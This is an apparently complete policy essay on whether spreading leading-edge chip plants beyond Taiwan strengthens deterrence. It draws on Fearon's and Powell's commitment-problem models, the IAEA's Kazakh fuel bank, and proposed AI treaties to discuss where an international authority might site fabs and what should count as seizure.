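With *A* = 10, *B* = 6 and *W* = 60, the result depends on how far the chance of intervention falls. If it falls by 5 percentage points, say from 60% to 55%, then *q* is 0.05 and *B* + *qW* is 9. This is less than *A*, so dispersal makes an attack slightly less attractive. If it falls by 10 points, *B* + *qW* is 12, which is more than *A*, so dispersal makes an attack more attractive. The two sides are equal when *q* is (*A* − *B*)/*W*, or about 0.067, a fall of about 6.7 points.

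Nobody can estimate the chance of American intervention to within 5 percentage points. Two analysts could agree about China's losses and the chips and still reach opposite conclusions, because one expects Congress and the president to care slightly less about Taiwan.

The other numbers matter too, as these invented cases show:

| Case | *A* | *B* | *q* | *W* | *B* + *qW* | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
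| Intervention becomes slightly less likely | 10 | 6 | 0.05 | 60 | 9 | Slightly stronger |
| Intervention becomes much less likely | 10 | 6 | 0.10 | 60 | 12 | Weaker |
| Export controls have already cut China off | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 60 | 7 | Stronger |
| Intervention would cost China more | 10 | 6 | 0.05 | 100 | 11 | Weaker |
| Chips matter only to Washington | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 60 | 3 | Weaker |

The last case is a problem for people who believe that Beijing cares only about politics. If they are right, harming rivals was never a motive for an attack, so spreading the plants removes no motive. It can then only weaken deterrence, unless American support for Taiwan does not depend on chips either.

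The calculation compares an attack before dispersal with an attack afterwards, and doesn't show whether either would be worthwhile. If China expects an attack to leave it 50 units worse off than peace, a change of one or two units will not matter. If it expects to be only 1 unit worse off, the case with *q* = 0.10, where dispersal raises the value of an attack by 2 units, would make an attack better than peace. Dispersal can change China's decision only if China is already close to attacking.

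### Would China attack before the plants were ready?

Leading-edge plants take years to build, so China would see the change coming. Some people worry that it might attack while Taiwan's chips still matter. That worry makes sense only if the new plants would make an attack less valuable to China. With *q* = 0.05, an attack is worth 1 unit less to China once the plants are open, so it has some reason to hurry. With *q* = 0.10, an attack is worth 2 units more, so China would do better to wait until the United States needed Taiwan less.

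Two objections to dispersal therefore conflict. If Washington will lose interest in Taiwan once it has its own plants, China has a reason to wait. China has a reason to attack soon only if the plants would make a later attack less rewarding, which is the purpose of building them.

Even then, a government that prefers peace to war today will not attack just because war will be a worse choice tomorrow. It also has to expect the peace to get worse. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains how this expectation can lead to war between rational governments. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But they may still fight, he argues, because no one can force a state to keep its promises.

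Suppose one state is about to grow stronger relative to another. To avoid a war now, it promises not to use its future strength to demand more. But the declining state knows that its rival will have every reason to break that promise once it is stronger. If the expected decline is large compared with what the declining state would lose by fighting, it does better by attacking at once. This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not fear a future attack.

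Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders saw Russia's military power growing. Even if Russia never attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, and it could not have credibly promised beforehand not to. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

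If the United States could manage without Taiwanese chips, it would have less to lose from a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China might therefore fear that the United States would support Taiwan's independence more openly or tighten export controls on China. An American president could promise not to do either, but the next president might ignore the promise.

Powell (2006) generalised Fearon's argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A state will fight if power is about to shift against it by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. Suppose China and its rivals are dividing some benefit that lasts for many years, and that war would destroy 20% of it. China's rivals now have a 40% chance of winning, so if China attacks, it has a 60% chance of getting the remaining 80%, which is worth 48% of the original benefit on average.

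If the rivals' chance of winning will jump to 70% next year, they could then expect to get 56% by fighting, so they would accept no less in a settlement. That would leave China 44%, which is less than it could expect from attacking now. If their chance will rise to only 60%, they would settle for 48%, and China could keep 52% without a war. If *d* is the fraction that war destroys and both sides are patient, China does better by attacking first when the rivals' chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points in this example.

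The speed of the rise in the rivals' chance of winning matters as well as its size. Suppose both sides value each year's benefits 5% less than the previous year's. China would still attack if that chance were about to jump by 30 points. It would not attack if the chance rose by 3 points a year for ten years, because its rivals would accept a smaller share while they were still weak, and China could do well for most of a decade without fighting. A government that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would attack even if the rise were gradual.

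New fabs fit this argument poorly. They do not directly change who would win a battle in the Taiwan Strait, and they are arriving slowly. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October 2026 that the island would probably still make 70% to 80% of the chips in question in 2035, according to Global Times. The supply of finished accelerators could shift more suddenly, because companies outside Taiwan can supply very few of them without advanced packaging, and American packaging plants due in 2028 and 2029 will remove that obstacle. But unless those plants are very large, they will meet only a small part of demand at first, so they probably won't cause a large, rapid shift either.

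AI itself might cause a war. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that a state may be tempted to act before a rival's lead becomes permanent.

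If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was close to such a lead, they could delay it by stopping the supply of chips from Taiwan. Spreading the plants would eventually take that option away, so they might want to use it first. The recommendation to build fabs at home therefore carries some of the risk that the same strategy describes. Leaving the plants in Taiwan would not remove the motive, though, and would give China longer to act on it.

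### Does it matter who gets the new plants?

The effect on deterrence would depend on whether the United States took the new plants for itself, shared them with its allies, or accepted plants in rival countries, including China.

| Where the new plants go | Harm to China's rivals from an attack | China's own losses | American reason to defend Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | Much smaller for its main rival | Somewhat smaller | Weakened most |
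| American allies | Smaller, if their plants survive the war | Somewhat smaller | Weakened less |
| Rivals, including China | Smaller | Much smaller | Weakened |

American policy mostly aims at the first. In October 2026 President Trump announced that the Pentagon would put $1.5 billion into chip production in North Carolina, and at the same event Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that Taiwan was too far from the United States. Trump has said the United States will soon have half of the world's chip production. Kung replied that he did not know how Trump had calculated that share.

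Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, used these remarks in an article about Taiwanese fears that the shield was being diluted. It quoted Tseng Hsien-ying, a Taipei city councillor and former TSMC engineer, who worried that the loss of money, staff, technology and customers could weaken the shield within two to five years. The quotations may be fair, but the paper has an interest in showing Taiwan that its main protector is taking its industry away.

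American support for Taiwan could fall as soon as politicians believe that the United States no longer needs the island's chips, but the harm from an attack would fall only once the new fabs and packaging plants were working. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that American plants will make much difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labour and water. In the earlier calculation, *q* might therefore rise years before *A* does. If the harm to rivals had fallen by only 1 unit and the chance of intervention by 5 points, dispersal would weaken deterrence even with no change in China's own losses, because *qW* would be 3.

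Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's dependence on their chips protects them. Asia Times links this belief to the government's refusal to make half of America's chips in the United States, and says it has some merit but also limits. One limit is that the United States can use this dependence against Taiwan. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable* warns that Taiwan's dominance in chips could bring higher tariffs and demands for costly concessions, and recommends that Taiwan seek a wider range of partners.

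Sharing production among allies is closer to what some American experts recommend. Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026) reports that Glenn Tiffert of Stanford University's Hoover Institution urged Taiwan to expand chip production with trusted partners overseas while keeping enough resources for its other industries. If many of the new plants were in Japan and South Korea, the United States would still depend on chips from East Asia and would have reason to keep the region's sea routes open. Several governments would also have a direct interest in preventing a war nearby.

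The disadvantage of putting plants elsewhere in the region is that a war over Taiwan could reach them too. Japanese bases were essential to the American defence of Taiwan in the CSIS war games, so China might attack Japan, and the war would disrupt shipping throughout the region. Plants in Arizona are much safer. It could make sense to split production, with enough in the United States to get through a war and enough in Asia to give Americans a reason to prevent one.

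Other Americans doubt that plants abroad can replace deterrence in the strait soon. David Feith, a former official on the US National Security Council, said in Taipei in June 2026 that Taiwan's role in AI would be irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reports that Feith was concerned about underinvestment in asymmetric defence, meaning weapons such as mobile missiles that a small force can use against a larger one. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests using American dependence to persuade Washington and Beijing that stability in Taiwan is good for business. Neither recommendation conflicts with building plants elsewhere. More missiles would increase an attacker's losses whether or not American forces intervened, and so might make up for some loss of American interest.

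Spreading leading-edge plants would resemble the 1946 plan only if rival countries had them. The board wanted governments that feared one another to have similar plants on their own soil. An American programme that puts plants in the United States and Japan insures one side and does not reassure China.

Fearon's theory gives a reason to include China. A state growing stronger may be able to avoid a preventive war by transferring part of the source of its strength to the state that feels threatened. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. If China had access to leading-edge plants of its own, it would have less to fear from American plants and less reason to want the ones in Taiwan.

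If China had leading-edge plants, it would lose much less by attacking Taiwan, and it could use the chips for military AI. The United States would then have to worry about the terms a stronger China might demand for peace. Powell's analysis suggests that such a transfer is safer in small steps, because each side can adjust its demands as power changes. In his version of the model, war becomes certain only if a single concession shifts the chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the benefit that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the benefit, that threshold is 25 percentage points. Governments could add fabs one at a time, but knowledge of how EUV machines work would be harder to transfer in stages and impossible to take back.

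No government involved is proposing anything like this. The United States and the Netherlands are keeping EUV machines out of China, and China is trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, each rival will have leading-edge plants, with no agreement about where to put them and no international owner whose removal could give warning.

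## Where would an international authority put chip plants, and what would count as seizure?

An international authority that owned the leading-edge chip plants would probably do best to put complete sets of fabs, memory plants and packaging plants in about five countries that no single army could overrun. It could treat some acts by a host government, such as sending in soldiers or expelling the staff, as seizure without further debate. It would need to investigate refused visas or missing chips before treating them as seizure. No government has proposed such an authority. Recent proposals for AI treaties would have inspectors track the chips that fabs make but contain hardly any rules on where the fabs should be.

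### Siting rules

The simplest rule is a ceiling on any host's share of world output. A ceiling of 20% would require at least five hosts. Taiwan's share is far above 20% now and probably still will be in 2035.

The ceiling would have to apply separately to logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, because an accelerator needs all three. A country with a tenth of the world's fabs and all of the world's advanced packaging would satisfy a ceiling on fabs but could still cut off everyone's supply of accelerators.

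Counting by country also misses wars that cross borders. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and Germany each had a fifth of the plants, none would exceed 20%, but a war in East Asia could stop three-fifths of production. A chip authority should therefore also limit the total share within reach of any one army. Long-range missiles can hit a fab almost anywhere, so a workable definition of "reach" would probably cover only invasion, blockade and short-range missiles.

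All five hosts are also friendly to the United States. To recreate the strategic balance of 1946, the authority would have to put plants in China too. Even then, China would see most of the other hosts as likely opponents, much as the Soviet Union did in 1947.

Limits on stocks would reduce what a host could seize on the first day, but a limit of two weeks' output would still allow large stocks. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, two weeks of NVIDIA's output would equal about 885,000 H100s, roughly what Huawei makes in a year. Split equally among five sites, that stock would leave each host with the equivalent of about 177,000 H100s on its soil. The authority could instead ship finished chips every few days and keep an emergency reserve in countries without plants, though those countries might then seize the reserve.

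### What five equal sites would save

Suppose the five sites are A to E, and A and B are neighbours. In the best arrangement, each site makes a fifth of the world's dies, memory and packaging. The other two save money by concentrating some steps. The table gives the share of normal accelerator output that survives, assuming the remaining sites cannot produce more than usual.

| Sites lost | Every step at every site | Packaging only at A, dies and memory at all five | Dies at A and B, memory at C and D, packaging at E |
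|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| E | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| A and B | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Putting all the packaging at A is especially dangerous if A's own government seizes it. A would then have all the packaging and a fifth of the dies and memory, while the other four hosts would have the rest of the dies and memory but no way to join them. For as long as its foreign supplies lasted, A could be the only country making accelerators.

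The authority could prevent this by building two packaging plants in countries far apart, each able to handle 80% of normal output, instead of putting packaging at all five sites. If one host seized its site, the other four would still have 80% of the dies and memory. Even if the seized site included one of the packaging plants, the other could handle all of them. This would take 60% more packaging capacity than the world normally needs.

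Spare capacity in the fabs would help too. If the authority lost one of five complete sites, the other four would each have to make 25% more to restore normal output, and if it lost two, the other three would each have to make 67% more. A company that sells everything it can make has little reason to leave machines idle, so the authority would have to pay for the spare capacity.

Even without spare capacity, the five sites would greatly reduce the damage. Losing one site for a year would leave the world about 12% short of its planned AI computing capacity, and losing two would leave it about 24% short, compared with about 60% if all production stopped.

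### The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA already keeps valuable property on a host country's territory. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which operates the store. This fuel bank is for countries whose normal suppliers cut them off for political reasons. The IAEA says the bank can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years.

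Even this modest project took more than a decade. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million if the IAEA approved a bank and its members gave another $100 million within about two years. The group had to extend its deadline three times, according to UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, when only Kazakhstan had offered to host one. The board approved the host agreement in June 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015). The agreement came into force in January 2017, and the uranium arrived in 2019.

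Technical needs limited where the fuel bank could go. IAEA officials recommended an existing enrichment or fuel plant, because its staff could empty and refill a damaged cylinder. The bank is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan. A chip authority would have even less choice, since a fab also needs steady power, very pure water and hundreds of experienced engineers.

The IAEA's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government* contains Kazakhstan's promises, and the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) reproduces them in full. The government, courts and parliament may not confiscate the IAEA's property. Kazakhstan may not ban the property's import or export, and it must tell the agency at once about any change in law or licensing that might affect the bank. The IAEA may fit its own locks and seals, and install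 equipment to watch for illegal removal or forcible seizure. The agency pays one euro a year for storage, while Kazakhstan pays for the electricity and its own staff.

A year earlier, the IAEA's board approved a Russian reserve of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. Russia owns that uranium and keeps it at its own plant, as UNIDIR explains. Russia would therefore be breaking a supply agreement, not seizing anything, if it refused to hand the uranium over, whereas Kazakhstan would be taking someone else's property if it kept the IAEA's uranium.

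The Kazakh bank is still weak evidence that a host would respect international ownership of a fab. Its uranium contains at most 4.95% uranium-235, far too little for a bomb, and Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, so it has little reason to take the bank's. The agreement does not give other countries plants or stocks to use if Kazakhstan breaks its promises. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, and the IAEA needed a separate transport agreement with Russia to get the uranium there. A chip authority would need similar agreements with the countries its supplies passed through.

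The IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan lasts ten years and renews for another ten unless either side gives a year's notice. If Kazakhstan ended it lawfully, the IAEA could remove the cylinders by train. A chip authority could not move a fab that way, so a host could wait for its agreement to expire and acquire most of a plant without seizing it. To prevent this, the authority would need a much longer agreement, or a right to remove or disable the main machines before it left.

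### Which acts should set off the alarm?

The 1946 board wanted "unambiguous and reliable danger signals", and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes a seizure as "a clear signal of warlike intent". A government can take control of a chip plant much less obviously. The Dutch order on Nexperia, for example, let the owner keep its shares and went unreported for 12 days.

The acts below are listed roughly from clearest to most ambiguous. The third column gives the nearest promise in Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA, and the last column suggests how a treaty on chip plants could treat the same act.

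| Act by the host | Possible innocent reason | Kazakhstan's promise | Rule for a chip plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers enter the plant | Fire or a terrorist threat | No entry without consent, except for emergencies and safety checks | Automatic alarm if they stay when asked to leave |
| The government expels the foreign staff | Danger nearby | No expulsion for official work | Automatic alarm |
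| A ministry or court takes control | A safety case | No confiscation or other interference | Automatic alarm when the order takes effect |
| The government stops exports | A customs dispute | No export bans | Automatic alarm after two weeks |
| The government refuses visas | Doubts about one person | Free visas, as quickly as possible | Investigation, unless staff numbers fall below an agreed minimum |
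| Chips go missing | Bad accounts or low yield | Access, seals and monitoring equipment | Investigation, with an automatic alarm if the host blocks it |

An automatic trigger must be an act that outsiders can see and date, and that a host is unlikely to commit by accident. The presence of soldiers at the gate alone would be a poor trigger. Kazakhstan provides the guards around the fuel bank, and its officials may enter without the IAEA's consent in an emergency if someone records and reports the visit. The treaty's trigger should therefore depend on who controls the plant and whether the soldiers leave. For legal orders, the treaty could require the host to report any order affecting the plant within a day, and treat failure to report as a violation. This rule would have exposed the Nexperia order much sooner.

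Missing chips are the hardest to deal with because even a small share of a fab's output is a lot of computing power. In the five-site example, each site makes the equivalent of about 12,600 H100s a day, counting only NVIDIA's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, but that smaller ones are much harder to find. A host could therefore fill a data centre of about that size by diverting one day's output from its site. Inspectors would have to count the chips at the plant, because they might never find diverted chips afterwards.

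These triggers cover only the host's actions, so none would apply if another country blockaded it. The treaty could add a trigger for any government that stops fuel, materials or chips on their way to or from a plant. The stoppage would have to last some minimum time, perhaps a week, because customs officers stop ships for ordinary reasons. A country running a quarantine could stay below that limit by delaying each ship for six days, so the treaty would also have to count the total delay across ships.

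The harm from a false alarm would depend on the response to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five hosts has a 1% chance each year of trying to seize its plant, and always refuses visas first. Suppose also that refused visas cause a false alarm in 10% of years for each host. Over 20 years there would be about one real attempt and ten false alarms, so only about 9% of alarms would be real.

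If acting in time prevents a loss of *L* when the seizure is real, and causes a loss of *F* when it is not, the authority should act only if the chance of a real seizure is above *F*/(*F* + *L*). If *L* is 20, sending inspectors (*F* = 1) is worthwhile above about 5%, switching off the machines (*F* = 5) above 20%, and ending an international cap on chip production (*F* = 60) above 75%. Refused visas would therefore justify sending inspectors but nothing stronger. These numbers are guesses, and governments would argue about all of them, which is a good reason to agree beforehand on the response to each act.

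### What the AI treaty proposals say about plants

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, is the most detailed of these proposals. Its draft treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, a little less than some leading models of 2025 needed. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces it. Inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger, monitored one.

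The draft has siting rules for computers but none for fabs. A country may not spread its AI chips over so many places that inspectors cannot monitor them all, and it might have to make each cluster reachable within 12 hours from an international airport. For fabs, Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a declared data centre, and halting production at any plant where this is impossible. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, which would make it harder for a host to pass off diverted chips as defective.

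Under the draft, both the United States and China would have to consent to any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even within a country. Either could therefore block a new fab anywhere in the coalition by refusing consent. The draft directs them to consider whether the receiving country might divert the machines or leave the agreement, but not whether the plants would be spread safely.

Another recommendation, which points away from dispersal, is to keep advanced AI chip development and supply chains in a small group of countries. Scher and colleagues include it in a list of things that governments could do now. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give a reason for concentrating the chips themselves: fewer governments would have to take part for monitoring to work. They also suggest that inspectors could start tracking chips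 at the fabs. Their executive summary discusses where chips are but not where fabs should be, and they leave enforcement outside the paper's scope.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals, including these two. Six of the proposals would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would cap production. Their comparison has no category for where to put fabs. They argue that governments could stop production of new AI chips because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and suppliers exist. Five complete sites would give inspectors more to watch, but still far less than the many data centres that use the chips.

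Taiwan would be awkward for any of these schemes, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections, which the IAEA carries out under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. That might be enough for monitoring, but an agreement for an international authority to own Taiwan's fabs would be harder to reach, because China would probably object to any text that treated Taiwan as a host state. Yet China's promise not to seize the plants would matter more than Taiwan's.

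The draft is much stricter about withdrawal than Kazakhstan's agreement. A withdrawing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If a country hosting a fifth of the world's fabs refused to do this, other countries would face much the same problem as after a seizure, but with up to a year's warning.

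Scher and colleagues also mention the option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This reverses the 1946 idea by making seizure by the host the punishment for breaking the treaty. It would work only if both rivals trusted the host to seize the equipment when it should and to leave it alone otherwise. They did not put this option in the draft.

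### Would new sites give rivals the know-how?

An objection to dispersal is that each new host would learn to make leading-edge chips. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins their agreement, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. They would therefore restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, because chips usually last only a few years while a fab can keep making new ones.

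The usual reply is that a host can run a fab without being able to supply it. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that few companies supply the machines and the memory. Under the five-site plan, a host that seized its site would get a memory plant but would still need ASML's parts and engineers. The authority could keep only a few weeks of parts at each site and rotate foreign specialists through the most sensitive jobs.

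This would slow a host down, but its engineers would still learn how the steps fit together and how to raise the yield, and nobody can take that knowledge back. The EUV prototype that former ASML engineers built in Shenzhen shows that a determined government can also work on the missing machines. The draft treaty's ban on research into better chipmaking might delay that work, if governments obeyed it.

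Small stocks of parts would also make a blockade more effective. A plant with six months of supplies could keep running through a blockade, but its host country could use the same supplies to run it after a seizure. The authority might allow larger stocks in countries that fear attack and smaller ones in countries that others fear. This makes technical sense, but few governments would agree to be classed as a country that others fear.

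Keeping every site dependent on ASML would make the Netherlands a single point of failure, like the only packaging site in the example. If a war or a Dutch export ban stopped ASML's deliveries, all five sites would eventually have to shut down their EUV machines. China would probably not feel much safer with a fab that its rivals could stop. It might still accept the arrangement, because a fab that works in peacetime is better than none. But it would have a strong reason to keep developing its own machines.

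### Who would decide on a response, and how fast?

Some responses have to come within hours, because finished chips can leave a seized plant on the first day and someone might have to switch off the EUV machines before the host cuts communications. Raising output elsewhere is less urgent, because accelerators already on the way would keep reaching customers for up to two months.

The process for settling disputes in Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA would be far too slow for a chip plant. Disputes go to three arbitrators. The second side has six months to name its arbitrator, and the first two arbitrators have another six months to choose the third. A host could use up most of a plant's supplies before the hearing began.

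In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. It must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for a visit. But the Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed, so either could block the inspection of a plant it had seized.

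The draft gets round this by letting any member act alone. A country with credible evidence that another is breaking the agreement in order to develop superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and airstrikes. These are supposed to be a last resort, and the Council would review them afterwards, though presumably either power could block a finding against itself. It is unclear whether seizing a fab would justify such an attack. Making untracked chips would break the agreement, but a government could say it wanted them for phones.

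A chip authority could use a milder version of another rule in the draft. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body may tighten some limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The authority's director could have similar emergency power to switch off machines, stop deliveries of parts and move finished chips out of the country. The other governments would then have a month to decide what to do, without the accused host's vote. China might still expect to lose that vote, but a time limit and a fixed list of measures would reduce what a hostile majority could do to it.

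### What could the other plants do under a cap?

Under the 1946 plan, if one country seized the plants on its soil, the other host countries would respond by starting to make bombs in theirs. A chip authority could respond to a seizure by running its remaining plants harder. But if a treaty capped chip production, letting every plant run at full speed would end the cap.

Suppose each of the five sites can make 20 units of accelerators a year, and a treaty caps the world total at 50, so each makes 10. A host then seizes its site and produces as much as it can. In the worst case it keeps its foreign supplies and makes 20 units a year, or 40 if it also captures its neighbour's site. The other hosts could follow several rules:

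| Rule for the other hosts | Their output after one site is lost | World total | Their output after two sites are lost | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut back to keep the world at 50 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Keep making 10 each | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Replace what they lost | 50 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| Produce at full capacity | 80 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

If a country seized one site, the others would outproduce it under every rule, so they would not need to abandon their limits. If it seized two, they would stay ahead only by replacing the lost output or producing at full capacity. A treaty could let them replace lost output automatically and require a vote for anything more. They would then keep their own limit of 50 units and could return to the old quotas if the seizer gave the plants back.

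The spare capacity that makes this possible would also be available to a country that seized a plant. If each of the five sites could make only 12.5 units a year, a host that seized one would get 12.5, and the other four could still make 50. If it held two, it would get 25 and the remaining three could make 37.5. A small reserve is therefore safer than a large one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would similarly let the Council limit annual production, so that no country could build up enough chips or capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

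Matching the seizer would be much less useful if the treaty capped AI training because governments thought superintelligence itself was too dangerous to build. On that view, a second country training the same kind of system would add to the danger. The other hosts would do better to leave the cap in place, cut off the seizer's supplies and try to stop its data centres. They would also have to act against chips the seizer already had, which an embargo on its fab would not affect.
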